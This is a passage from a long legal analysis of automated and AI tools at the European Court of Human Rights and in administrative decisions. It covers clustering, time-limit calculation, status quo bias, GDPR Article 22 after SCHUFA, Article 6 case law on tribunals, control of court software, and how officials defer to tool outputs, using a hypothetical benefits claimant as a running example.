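Governments are now examining these developments through CDDH-TE, the drafting group that heard the talks. It works for the Steering Committee for Human Rights (CDDH), where member states discuss how the Convention system operates. According to the Council of Europe's *Use of new technologies by the ECtHR and new tendencies in litigation*, the group must submit two draft reports in time for the committee to adopt them by 31 December 2026. One covers the Court's use of new technologies, and the other covers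 unusual proceedings, such as conflict cases between states and cases against many states at once.

### Six functions and a test of suitability

Fikfak and Laurence Helfer, a law professor at Duke University, have proposed a way to decide which of these tasks software may perform. *Automating International Human Rights Adjudication in Strasbourg and Beyond* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) lists six functions, and the table shows where each falls on the path of an application.

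| Function | Where it would come in | Example | Fikfak and Helfer's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content capture | Registration | Turning paper forms into searchable text | Endorse |
| If-then calculations | Registration and simple admissibility questions | Checking a time limit | Endorse for initial registration |
| Decision trees and guidance on precedents | Single judge, committee and chamber | A series of questions that leads a lawyer to the relevant case law | Accept as a recommendation |
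| Summaries and translation | Any step after registration | A short version of a long application | Accept as support |
| Similarity clustering | Sorting and committee | Grouping complaints about the same prison | Endorse |
| Prediction | Admissibility and merits | Estimating whether a state violated the Convention | Reject for violations |

Fikfak and Helfer assess a tool by whether it preserves the essential attributes of human judging, in which they include discretion, agency, dignity, fairness and individualised justice. Recommendations can pass this test if people remain free to accept, change or reject them. Fikfak and Helfer also want the Court to tell the parties about its use of such tools.

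Clustering is acceptable because it organises the work. If 400 prisoners complain about the same overcrowded prison, one lawyer can read their applications together, treat them alike and notice that the problem lies with the prison rather than with individual guards. A judge must still decide whether there was a violation. A prediction, by contrast, suggests an answer to the question the judge must decide, based on what happened to other people. Fikfak and Helfer reject such predictions even when a human makes the final decision. At the meeting in May 2026, Fikfak extended the objection to admissibility questions that require much discretion, such as whether a complaint is "manifestly ill-founded".

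The Court's then president, Marko Bošnjak, took a less firm position. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he left open whether AI should help judges to decide or draft, calling the question "more of a moral than technical one".

The harder problem is that clustering applications can come close to predicting their outcomes. In the committee procedure, the Court usually expects to find a violation in a group of similar cases. Once an application is in the group, the government need not comment on the law, the module calculates the compensation, and the draft judgment follows a template. Suppose a prisoner complains about a crowded cell and adds, in one paragraph, that guards withheld his insulin. If a tool puts his application in the overcrowding group and nobody reads that paragraph, he may win on the crowded cell and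 never get an answer about the insulin.

A Registry lawyer now decides that an application belongs to a group before the module is used, which provides some protection. The planned tools might propose the group instead. Clustering would then pass Fikfak and Helfer's test only if the lawyer looked for differences between the applications as well as similarities, which would take up some of the time that clustering was meant to save.

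Summaries raise a similar problem. Fikfak considers summary and translation software generally uncontroversial, but warns that translation tools handle some smaller languages badly and can flatten the emotional language in which people describe ill-treatment. Ms Lenart lost in the national court partly because a summary omitted one document. A Strasbourg summary could just as easily omit the undisclosed score, particularly if the applicant mentions it late and in lay terms.

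### The four-month limit

Fikfak and Helfer give time limits as an example of if-then calculations. A program can count four months more reliably than a tired lawyer, but it needs a starting date, and finding that date can require legal judgment.

The period runs from the final decision on the remedies the applicant had to use. A remedy counts only if it is effective, which roughly means that the applicant could use it as of right and that it could have redressed the violation. Requests to reopen a closed case normally do not count. Where no effective remedy exists, time generally runs from the act or from the day the applicant learned of it. In a continuing situation, it may not start until the situation ends.

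Suppose Ms Lenart received the administrative court's judgment on 10 January and the appeal court's refusal to hear her case on 2 June. After the newspaper report, she asked the administrative court to reopen the case, and it refused on 5 September. She sent her application to Strasbourg on 20 September.

| Decision treated as final | Date received | Last day to apply | Application of 20 September |
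|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative court's judgment | 10 January | 10 May | Too late |
| Appeal court's refusal to hear the case | 2 June | 2 October | In time |
| Refusal to reopen the case | 5 September | 5 January | In time |

The second row is probably right, but only someone who knows how appeals work in her country can be sure. If the appeal was an exceptional remedy she did not need to try, the first row applies and she is more than four months late. If she had skipped the appeal and it was an effective remedy, the Court could have rejected her application because she had not used her national remedies. If she had waited until November to apply, a program that used the latest decision in the file would have wrongly accepted her application.

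Her complaint about the score complicates the matter further because she did not know about the score during the national proceedings and so could not have objected to it there. A lawyer might argue that the time limit for this complaint started running with the newspaper report, or that she first had to give the national courts a chance to deal with it, and neither argument can be settled by arithmetic.

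Crootof (2019) likewise argues in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* that even apparently simple laws leave much to interpret. Her example is speed limits, which different groups of programmers had to turn into code. Fikfak and Helfer's other example of an if-then question is jurisdiction, which is simple when someone complains about a court in Berlin. In the thousands of applications about the war in Ukraine, it can depend on which state effectively controlled a village on a given day. Bakırcı lists jurisdiction among the complex and sensitive issues that these cases raise.

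The if-then category could still be used more narrowly. A program could calculate the deadline from every decision in the file, as in the table, and leave the choice of row to a lawyer. It could also mark applications that are late on every row, though a lawyer would still have to check for continuing situations and missing documents. The program would also need updating when the law changes. Applicants had six months until February 2022, for example, so any program using that period had to be updated while still applying it to older national decisions.

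### A living instrument and past judgments

Fikfak and Helfer's distinction between organising cases and predicting their outcome would make sense for many courts. There is a further reason for caution at the Strasbourg Court, which reads the Convention as a living instrument. Judges interpret the text in the light of present-day conditions, so a complaint that failed thirty years ago may succeed now under the same wording.

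In three British cases on the legal recognition of transgender people, *Rees* (1986), *Cossey* (1990) and *Sheffield and Horsham* (1998), the Court held that the United Kingdom did not violate the right to respect for private life by refusing to change the sex recorded on a birth certificate. In *Christine Goodwin* (2002), it unanimously held that the lack of legal recognition did violate that right. A model trained on the outcomes of the three earlier cases would have predicted that Christine Goodwin would lose.

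Fikfak and Helfer call this tendency of data-driven tools status quo bias. The Registry does not report using any tool that predicts violations, but the bias could also arise earlier, when applications are sorted. Suppose the Gateway learned to suggest routes from those that lawyers chose for similar applications. New legal arguments have few predecessors, and the facts around them may look like those of many rejected complaints. In May 2026 the Registry said that none of the Court's judgments so far concerned AI as such. For Ms Lenart's application, the tool would find many failed complaints about benefits and no judgment about a hidden score. If the lawyer followed its suggestion, a single judge would probably reject her application with standard reasons, and no chamber would know it had missed the chance to rule on a new question.

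A chatbot for case law would have a related weakness. Fikfak points out that the case law looks large but is thin when divided by subject, with only a handful of judgments on slavery and forced labour. A chatbot may also present the general rule from a judgment without the facts that explain the outcome, which encourages lawyers to apply the rule where it doesn't belong.

Bias can also enter through the choice of judgments used to train a model. Fikfak (2021) examined the words that a well-known 2016 model had used to predict violations of Article 3, the ban on torture and inhuman treatment, and found "Ukraine" among them. Yet among the 2,868 Article 3 cases in the Court's public database, 87% of those against Ukraine ended in a violation, compared with 90% for Russia and 94% for Romania. She suspects that the researchers' sample contained too many Ukrainian cases.

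She thinks training on every judgment would not solve the problem, because a few states account for a very large share of the case law and the model would give too much weight to features of their cases. Even a perfectly accurate national average would be a bad reason for finding a violation, since a state's record does not prove what happened in a particular police station. The percentages also come from cases that had passed the Registry's filtering. A tool trained on them and used to assess incoming applications, most of which fail, would predict far too many violations.

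Crootof's argument goes beyond prediction. She writes about American common law, in which judges develop the law case by case, and thinks that any legal rule becomes harder to change once people turn it into software. Changing a program takes money and staff, and institutions tend to keep what they have. The choices built into a program are also harder to see than a statute, so users may not realise there is anything to challenge. Crootof compares this with American highways and railway lines that planners laid out to keep neighbourhoods segregated. Later generations attributed the segregation to personal choice.

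Crootof doubts that the human in the loop would notice when the law needs to change. Humans in such systems are meant to step in when a case is exceptional, but when social attitudes change, unfair results become common and no single case stands out. In the British birth-certificate cases, for example, each applicant's situation closely resembled the last one's, so a reviewer looking for unusual cases would have had little reason to stop at Christine Goodwin's. Crootof adds that reviewers may trust the tool too much, lose the skill to work without it, or come to see its framing of a case as natural.

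The Registry's 205 modules are an obvious place to look for such lock-in, although they involve no machine learning. A module exists because the case law on a subject is settled, and it makes following that case law very easy. A lawyer who wants to argue that the settled answer is wrong must take the application out of the fast track and write something new. Ryngielewicz describes the modules as flexible and adaptable to each country and type of case. That answers the technical worry, but it does not show that busy lawyers will take cases out of the fast track when they should.

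### Human habit and outdated precedents

Fikfak and Helfer themselves suggest one reply, which is that decision trees and precedent guidance could identify older precedents for possible review. The judgments may already contain the information needed for this. The Court rejected the privacy complaint in *Rees* by 12 votes to 3, in *Cossey* by 10 to 8 and in *Sheffield and Horsham* by 11 to 9, and it said repeatedly that states should keep the matter under review. A tool that recorded only "no violation" would miss this, but one that tracked close votes, dissenting opinions and changes in national law could have alerted the judges that the case law might need review.

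The idea is promising, but the Registry does not list such a tool among those it uses or tests, and a flag has an effect only if somebody has time to act on it. The closest thing in place is a platform where Registry lawyers analyse developments in the case law and publish weekly updates, with material selected and written by people.

Another reply is that human courts also follow habit. The Strasbourg judges took sixteen years to move from *Rees* to *Christine Goodwin* without any software influencing them, and the Registry has used templates since 1996. *Taming the Digital Leviathan*, an essay on automation and human rights, argues that critics should rely on evidence and weigh human failures against those of machines. By that standard, critics would have to show that lawyers with a tool favour past outcomes more than lawyers without it, not just that the tool favours them. Nobody has reported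 such a comparison for Strasbourg.

Software can be easier to change than people. When the Grand Chamber departs from an earlier judgment, the Registry can correct the affected module once, but it may take longer for every lawyer to absorb the new rule. Crootof also concedes that lock-in can be desirable. A society may want to make some rules hard to erode, and few people would object to a module that made it difficult to forget that the ban on torture has no exceptions.

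Still, human habit has some advantages over a tool's. The Court's judges serve a single nine-year term, so new judges who did not vote in the old cases regularly join. Judges also publish dissents, which a losing applicant can cite in the next case. If many lawyers rely on one tool, they will also tend to miss the same new arguments, whereas people reading separately will miss different ones.

### The cost of delay

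The main argument for automation is that it could reduce delay. Fikfak and Helfer (2026), in *AI and Courts*, list faster processing among the benefits, along with better detection of patterns in the case law and more time for judges and staff to do complex work. A judgment on overcrowding helps a prisoner much less if it arrives after release. Complaints about detention conditions currently come from 18 member states. The unit for conflict cases has around 25 lawyers and assistants for about 7,500 individual applications, or about 300 each, and many of these concern killings, disappearances or torture.

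A tool should therefore not be compared with a lawyer who has a whole afternoon for each application. Without software, the Registry would have to keep applicants waiting longer or read their applications faster, and a hurried lawyer can also overlook the insulin or the undisclosed score.

It is hard to tell, however, how much time the software has saved. Ryngielewicz says it played a large part in clearing the old backlog of inadmissible cases, but single judges replaced committees of three for such cases around the same time, and that alone would have saved a lot of work. The modules have also helped most with inadmissible and repetitive applications, which were already the easiest. The Gateway aims partly to reduce the backlog of well-founded applications that are not repetitive. Applicants in these cases have the most to gain from a faster procedure. They also raise many of the new questions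 through which the Convention develops, so the risk of reproducing old outcomes is greatest in these cases.

The relative importance of speed and accuracy also varies from step to step. If one in a hundred of the 22,210 inadmissibility decisions in 2024 was wrong, about 220 people permanently lost a good case, however quickly they got an answer. If a tool wrongly sends an application to a chamber, the judges lose some time but can still reject it. Tools that send doubtful applications for closer review are therefore much easier to justify than tools that recommend rejection. Fikfak asks the Court to test how lawyers and tools interact before it introduces a chatbot or anything similar, and the sorting stage would be a sensible place to begin.

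The Court can also save time by no longer deciding repetitive cases one by one. In *Burmych and Others v. Ukraine* (2017), the Grand Chamber struck out more than 12,000 applications about national judgments that Ukraine had failed to enforce. It left the matter to the Committee of Ministers, the body of government representatives that supervises compliance with the Court's judgments. The applicants received no individual ruling and no compensation from the Court. Bakırcı asked the drafting group whether the Court should reconsider that approach and develop a new policy for mass cases. A template judgment with a calculated sum would usually be better for the applicants than having their cases struck out in this way.

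## When a decision is still the judge's or official's own

The signatures in Ms Lenart's case determine who is responsible for the decisions. Whether the official and the judge also made those decisions themselves is a separate legal question. Data protection law offers one answer for cases involving scores. Administrative law has older rules about who may exercise a public power, and the Convention has a concept of what makes a body a court.

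### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when the person explicitly consents, or when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards. A benefits office would normally need a law of this kind to make them.

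The word "solely" in Article 22 suggests that having a person approve the result is enough to avoid the rule. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case gave the CJEU its first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

A woman known as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the decisions about contracts. On this view, Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA because it made no decision.

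The CJEU disagreed and read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Everyone accepted that the scoring was automated profiling. The effect on OQ was significant because, as the German court had found, a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. Where a score plays such a "determining role", producing it is already a decision under Article 22. The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

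Under the ruling, a decision can count as automated even if a human signs it. Although a bank employee refused the loan, the decision that mattered came earlier, when no human was involved. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation must comply even if nobody complains.

The meaning of drawing "strongly" on a score is less clear. Suppose officials end the benefit in 92 of every 100 files that the city's model flags. They may be following the score, or the model may be good at finding overpayments, which the officials confirm by checking each file. The percentage is the same in both cases, so somebody would have to look at files in which the other evidence contradicted the score to tell them apart.

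### From credit agencies to public authorities

The CJEU's broad reading of "decision" in SCHUFA does not depend on how many organisations are involved. A city could still argue that the ruling doesn't apply to it, because the case involved three parties, with one company calculating the score and another deciding. Ms Lenart's city does both, so it can't claim not to know how the score came about. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner saw a similarity between credit agencies and AI systems that do preparatory work.

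An Austrian case raised the same point within a single authority. The public employment service had developed a program that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups, which affected the support they could expect. A lower court had seen no problem under Article 22 because counsellors had the last word. In December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside and required the lower court to establish whether the counsellors' decisions would in practice draw strongly on the program's result.

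Other authorities have concentrated on what the human does. In 2018 the EU's data protection regulators advised that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all relevant data. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in a dispute about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic.

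The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced the former Article 22 framework in the United Kingdom, according to *Without fear or favour*, a June 2026 Courts and Tribunals Judiciary speech by Dame Victoria Sharp, who heads the King's Bench Division of the English High Court. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it lacks meaningful human involvement, and anyone assessing this must consider how far profiling led to the decision.

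Ms Lenart's official did more than click a button. He asked her about her brother and could have left the benefit in place. But he saw the score without the reasons for it, so he could not tell that it rested largely on the registration she was explaining. He may have thought he had two pieces of evidence against her when he had one. Whether Article 22 applies would depend on how he and his colleagues generally treat flagged files, which Ms Lenart can't find out by herself.

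Winning this point might not help Ms Lenart much. If a statute authorises the scoring, the city may use it as long as she can obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the result. Article 22 also fits the court's summariser poorly, because a summary doesn't rate her and nobody could say how often judges "follow" it.

### Delegation and fettered discretion

Long before computers, lawyers had to deal with officials who signed decisions other people had made. In English law, an authority may not hand its power to someone else unless the law allows it. It also may not fetter its discretion by applying a policy so rigidly that it no longer considers the individual case.

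In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted permission to extract gravel from good farmland. The housing minister had the power to decide, but his policy was to refuse permission for such land whenever the agriculture minister objected. The agriculture minister objected, and the housing minister refused. The High Court quashed the refusal because, although the housing minister had formally made the decision, his policy had in effect given it to the agriculture minister, who had no power to make it.

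If a risk score took the agriculture minister's place, the case would resemble that of a city that always stops the benefit at 80 points. The High Court objected to the way the housing minister had excluded every other consideration, even though the agriculture minister had received no formal delegation. The same objection could therefore apply to the use of a program, even if, as some lawyers may argue, a program is an instrument like a calculator and one can only delegate to a person.

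Authorities may still have firm policies. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), a company had spent over four million pounds on gas cylinders that cost about 20 pounds each, and the Board refused a grant because it never paid for items under 25 pounds. The House of Lords accepted this because an authority may have a rule if it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. So the city may use a threshold to decide which files an official opens. Officials may even start by assuming that a flagged file contains an overpayment, as long as what the claimant says could still change the result.

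An Australian case shows that requiring a human decision can also hurt the citizen. Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest, and received a letter from the tax office that appeared to settle everything if he paid about 839,000 dollars by a certain date. He paid, but the tax office then demanded the rest of the interest. An official had produced the letter by entering data into a template and had not read it before it went out. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a majority of the Full Federal Court held that there had been no decision to waive the interest, because nobody had gone through the mental process of making one. One judge dissented, partly because more and more decisions would be made without such a process.

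The dissent seems preferable, because it is odd to let an authority disown a letter on the ground that nobody thought about it, though it makes sense to let a citizen challenge the letter on that ground. German law avoids this problem. An administrative act generally means what its recipient could reasonably understand it to mean, and a court can separately examine whether the authority made it lawfully.

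Ms Lenart would also have a fairly simple argument against the reclaim under German law, because the reclaim was discretionary. An authority that doesn't notice it has a choice, or doesn't use it, makes an error that usually leads a court to annul the decision. The city's letter contains no sign that the official considered her income, her brother's illness, or reclaiming less than the full 4,340 euros. She could make this argument without knowing that a score existed.

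It would not help with the end of the benefit itself, which was a bound decision. For that, she needed a court to reconsider whether her brother belonged to the household.

### Courts that took their answer from a ministry

Article 6 of the Convention guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". The Strasbourg Court accepts a body as a tribunal only if the body can examine all questions of fact and law that matter to the dispute, regardless of what the state calls it. In three cases, national courts had this power but gave it up.

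*Beaumartin v. France* concerned French owners who had lost property in Morocco and sought compensation under a treaty between the two countries. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, asked the foreign minister what the treaty meant. According to the Committee of Ministers' later summary of the complaint, the Conseil d'État considered itself bound by the minister's opinion. The European Court of Human Rights (1994) found a violation of Article 6. The minister belonged to the executive, and the owners had no say in his answer.

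In *Terra Woningen v. the Netherlands* (1996), a landlord and a tenant disputed the rent for a home on polluted soil. The permitted rent depended on whether the pollution seriously endangered public health or the environment. The provincial authorities had decided that the soil needed cleaning up, and the Dutch judge treated that decision as settling the question and did not examine the danger himself. The Strasbourg Court held that he had deprived himself of jurisdiction over facts that were crucial to the case.

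Yamina Chevrol had an Algerian medical degree and wanted to practise in France under a declaration from 1962. French law made this depend on whether Algeria was also applying the declaration. The Conseil d'État again asked the foreign minister, who said that it was not. Mrs Chevrol complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the minister's assessment bound the Conseil d'État and that she could not challenge it. She had documents from Algerian authorities suggesting that Algeria was applying the declaration. The Strasbourg Court found a violation in 2003, because the Conseil d'État had voluntarily given up its power to examine evidence that might have decided the case.

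Together these judgments support the view that a tribunal must decide the relevant questions of fact and law itself, and that it fails to do so if it treats someone else's finding as conclusive. One could argue that a judge who adopts a tool's output without examining it fails in the same way. If the judges had relied on a program's output stating that Algeria did not apply the declaration and had put Mrs Chevrol's documents aside, the result for her would have been the same, because nobody with the power to decide would have considered the evidence in her favour.

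### Is an unexamined output the same thing?

The Strasbourg Court has not taken this further step, and there are serious objections to it. The French and Dutch courts considered themselves bound, so arguing against the finding was pointless, but a judge with an AI tool can depart from its output at any time. If Ms Lenart's lawyer points to page 212, the judge can read that page and decide differently from the tool.

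The CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) are meant to protect this freedom. An AI system's output must never bind judges, who need not justify departing from it and should be able to opt out of receiving suggestions. If judges had to explain in writing why they departed from the tool but not why they agreed with it, a tired judge would have a reason to agree. However, the guidelines also recommend that judges should not have to activate the system themselves and that procedural law should determine its use in advance, which is hard to reconcile with a right to opt out.

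A judge's freedom to depart from an AI tool's output is weaker evidence than it seems that the decision is her own. In *Chevrol*, the Strasbourg Court stressed that the Conseil d'État had limited itself voluntarily. The judges' freedom to examine the evidence did not matter, because they had not examined it. However, they had declined to do so openly and as a matter of principle, whereas a judge who falls into the habit of accepting AI summaries does not announce it and may open the file in the next case.

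Another objection is that judges have always relied on other people's work. Clerks write memos and drafts, and some judges change little in them. Courts have been reluctant to inquire into how a signed judgment was prepared. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), the trial judge had copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs of his judgment from the claimants' written argument. The Supreme Court of Canada did not think this alone was enough to set the judgment aside. It presumed that judges do their job, and required evidence that this one had not considered the issues. The Strasbourg Court's own single judges also work from drafts that Registry lawyers prepare, so it is hard to imagine that court ruling that a judge who signs a draft prepared by others has not decided the case.

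The case law on experts is more helpful. In *Mantovanelli v. France* (1997), a European Court of Human Rights case, two parents blamed a hospital for their daughter's death. The French court appointed a medical expert, who interviewed staff and read documents without involving the parents. His report did not bind the court, but the Strasbourg Court considered it likely to have a preponderant influence on the judges, because it answered practically the same question they had to answer, in a field they did not know. The Strasbourg Court found a violation of Article 6 because the parents could not comment effectively on the report, which was the main piece of evidence. Influence can therefore matter under Article 6 even if nobody is bound, but the Strasbourg Court did not say that the French judges had stopped being a tribunal.

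Stolper (2026), in *Judicial Impartiality and Artificial Intelligence*, uses the same two comparisons. A tool can act like a court officer, who manages documents and does research, or like an expert or Advocate General, the adviser who gives the CJEU a non-binding opinion on how to decide. Stolper expects fewer problems with tools that work like court officers. That is plausible for filing and scheduling, but Ms Lenart's summariser also did a court officer's work, and the judge missed the most important document because of it.

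Article 6 seems to be in danger when an output settles a decisive question in the case, the judge has not looked at the evidence behind it, and this results from the way the court works rather than from one judge's lapse. The claim that every unexamined output violates Article 6 goes too far. An instruction not to open the file unless a party objects to the summary would come close to *Terra Woningen*, and a workload that makes reading the file impossible could too. Vos (2026), who gave the *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, imagines a judge who has 1,000 recommended decisions to check. He thinks that economic and time pressure would inevitably lead the judge to approve them. Even at six minutes each, checking them would take 100 hours. The judge would be formally free to disagree, but the workload set by the court would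 make it practically impossible for her to find out when she should.

### Ms Lenart's judge

Ms Lenart's narrower claim probably fails, at least on what she could prove. Her judge looked up some pages and wrote the judgment herself. As far as anyone can tell, no rule or quota kept the judge from reading the rest, but she did not know that the lease existed. This would look to the Strasbourg Court like an ordinary mistake about the facts rather than a breach of Article 6.

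Her case is stronger if her lawyer mentioned the lease in his written argument. The Strasbourg Court held in *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994) that national courts must respond to arguments that could decide the case, and a judgment that ignores the lease fails to do so. Again, she would not need a theory about AI. If the lawyer also overlooked the lease, it would matter whether the judge had a duty to investigate the facts, as German administrative judges do.

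One reason to be stricter in administrative cases is that the official who decided about Ms Lenart's household worked for the city, which became her opponent in court. The Convention allows this only because an independent court can re-examine the decision. *Tsfayo v. the United Kingdom* (2006) also concerned housing benefit. A review board that included councillors from the authority paying the benefit did not believe Ms Tsfayo's explanation for claiming late, and the High Court had no power to decide for itself whether she was telling the truth. The Strasbourg Court found a violation. Ms Lenart's judge, by contrast, had the power to decide where the brother lived, and was the first independent person to consider the question. When a court uses a summary in a case like this, the summary replaces the only independent reading of the file.

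### Who controls the court's tool

The state is always a party to administrative cases, and a ministry often buys the court's software. If that ministry also writes the summariser's instructions, part of the government influences how the judge first sees a dispute with the government.

This can happen without bad faith. An instruction to "set out the authority's findings, then the claimant's objections" makes the authority's version the starting point and leaves the claimant to argue against it, even though the wording sounds neutral. A six-page limit may be sensible for most files but still cause a lease on page 212 to be left out. Sharp makes the same point about purchasing, writing that a model procured by the executive "may, without impropriety, reflect executive priorities". She also warns of "system capture", in which courts come to depend on a few proprietary systems that outsiders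 control and update invisibly, while the judges remain formally independent.

Judges in England's immigration tribunals, for example, have been trained to use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. The training materials encourage them to use it for case outlines, summaries of the evidence and lists of the disputed issues, which then go into a template for the decision. Judges must not use it for analysis. The courts service, HMCTS, describes a more limited tool, which focuses on transcribing decisions that judges dictate and does not help to weigh evidence. But a list of disputed issues already sets out what the judge has to decide, and she may not address an issue missing from it.

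HMCTS, an agency of the Ministry of Justice, announces its plan for adopting AI in *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* (2026). The appellant's opponent in an asylum appeal is the Home Office, a separate ministry of the same government. That government faces a record 104,400 pending asylum appeals. The justice secretary also wants AI tools that help judges find cases ready for trial and group similar hearings, according to The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice*.

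Under Article 6, the Strasbourg Court considers how judges are appointed and for how long, whether they are protected against outside pressure, and whether the court appears independent. The appearance of independence is the most relevant here, because a party with an objective reason to doubt it does not have to prove that the software favoured the state. Governments can reasonably reply that ministries have long paid for court buildings, computers and legal databases, and few people thought judges less independent as a result. Stolper explains that those earlier digital tools made little difference to impartiality because they did not directly affect how judges decided. Ministry funding alone is therefore not enough to raise a doubt. It matters more who writes the tool's instructions, who approves updates, who can inspect the results and who can switch the tool off.

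CEPEJ's guidelines differ between sections on who may control the system. Under the infrastructure section, the judiciary or a government body may run it, or courts may work with a commercial supplier. Under the privacy section, all technology and data should remain "under the exclusive control of the judiciary". Only this stricter rule would keep a ministry from configuring a tool for cases in which the state is a party. But the guidelines later allow commercial infrastructure under a formal contract, so "exclusive" can't mean that the courts own everything. The guidelines are more useful where they make two practical demands, that courts can check algorithms and training data through continuing audits and that they can change supplier without losing any functions.

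Many courts are some way from this. In an October 2025 CEPEJ survey, 46% of the 33 respondents said their courts used generative AI. Of these, 74% mentioned standard products such as Copilot or ChatGPT and 52% mentioned customised ones, with both answers possible. A court has little control over a standard product's training data, though it may control the instructions and documents it adds.

The English judges have chosen to control AI tools through a steering group linked to the lead judge for AI. Their position statement, as Legal Cheek quotes it, says the group is to be "the sole route for oversight" of developing, piloting and deploying the tools, and users can take concerns to it. The government also accepts that the judiciary makes its own rules for judges. A justice minister, Levitt (2025), in *Courts*, told Parliament that judges have their own procedures and policies. This gives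 judges a way to stop a tool they distrust. The group would also have to see changes made after approval, including changes to the instructions, to deal with Sharp's worry about invisible updates. For administrative cases, it would be sensible to bar any department that appears before the court from writing those instructions.

### Is there a right to a human judge?

If a judge's contribution can be as little as a signature, some will ask why the signature is needed. Vos thinks that people will come to trust machine decisions once they are shown to be as reliable as human ones, and that many will prefer an answer in minutes to a wait of months or years. He mentions eBay, which decides 60 million disputes a year, reportedly 90% of them without human involvement. But he opposes imposing machine-made judgments on people who have not freely consented. He also thinks an AI can probably never be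 an "independent and impartial tribunal" under Article 6, though he admits that some dispute this.

The text of Article 6 doesn't mention humans, since its drafters in 1950 had no reason to. A supporter of AI judges can add that Article 6 also promises a hearing within a reasonable time, which many human courts fail to provide. Lefley's *AI in the Courtroom* therefore bases the case for human judges on human dignity. On this reading, Article 6 protects people against dehumanisation, such as not being heard or not being subject to human judgment and empathy. Unlike complaints about accuracy, this argument doesn't weaken as models improve. But it is rather vague, because people differ about what dignity requires in a dispute over a parking fine, and someone who waits three years for a judge may not feel that the state is respecting their dignity either.

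In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), the Strasbourg Court accepted that an administrative authority may punish minor traffic offences as long as the person can then take the case to a proper tribunal. A state could argue that an automated first decision is no worse than an administrative one if a human judge can then re-examine the whole case. Vos similarly asks whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human. As with small claims generally, this safeguard protects only people who appeal.

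Consent is also a difficult basis for automated decisions. Companies can already agree to something close to them. In December 2025 the American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for smaller construction disputes argued only on paper. The AI drafts the award and a human arbitrator reviews it. A benefit claimant may be less free to refuse. The Strasbourg Court distinguished free from forced consent in *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018). The speed skater Claudia Pechstein had signed an arbitration clause because she could not otherwise compete professionally, so the Court treated the arbitration as compulsory and she kept her rights under Article 6. Ms Lenart's consent would be open to the same doubt if she had to choose between a program today and a judge in two years, with her rent due. CEPEJ's guidelines call for a ban on total automation of judicial decisions and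 for "meaningful access to a human judge", without relying on consent.

Vos finds the line between machine-made and machine-assisted decisions the hardest problem in this area, because AI will produce its assistance much faster than a judge can check it. Ms Lenart needed a judge who had seen the lease. A right to a human judge would not have changed anything for her, because she already had one.

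## Deference to the tool's output

The official in Ms Lenart's case was free to reject the score, and the judge was free to open the file, but both reached the result the software indicated. That doesn't prove they trusted it too much, because people follow good advice as well as bad.

Deference means giving a tool's output more weight than its reliability in the case at hand warrants. Reliance is justified when the weight matches that reliability, which can differ from the tool's overall accuracy. Suppose the city's model is right about 80% of the files it flags, but only about half of those it flags mainly because of a second adult in the population register, since people forget to change their registration. An official who knows only the overall figure will trust the score too much in those files, including Ms Lenart's.

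A person can be justified in relying on a tool and still be wrong. If a tool is right 99 times in 100 and nothing in the file suggests an error, an official who follows it in the one case it gets wrong is unlucky. One wrong decision is therefore weak evidence of deference.

### Different ways of misusing advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available information shows that it is wrong. The official would have shown this bias if he had gone with the 86 despite having the brother's lease on his desk. In the master's thesis *AI-Assisted Judging*, Sivri (2025) considers the risk greatest when people are overloaded or lack expertise in the subject. According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), people may also follow the computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility, which they can do whether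 or not they believe the output.

Anchoring works differently, in that the first figure a person sees pulls later estimates towards it, even if the person rejects that figure. If a draft letter proposes to reclaim 4,340 euros, an official who finds that harsh may settle on 3,500, although he would have chosen 1,000 without the draft. He has overridden the tool and probably feels independent, but the claimant must repay 2,500 euros more because of it. Human advice can have the same effect. Dyevre lists anchoring among the biases that controlled experiments have found in jurors and professional judges, most of which have nothing to do with software.

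In selective adherence, people follow a tool's advice mainly when it agrees with what they already believe. An official who suspects that people with irregular jobs hide income will accept a high score for a cleaner but look for a mistake in one for a teacher. He may override the tool quite often and for bad reasons.

Another error is unjustified rejection, in which the person overrides a correct output without good grounds. An official who dislikes the city's model might ignore its flag on a household with two undeclared salaries. Critics of AI in public administration write less about this error, but a warning that makes staff more suspicious of the tool can make it more common.

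### Why the following rate is not enough

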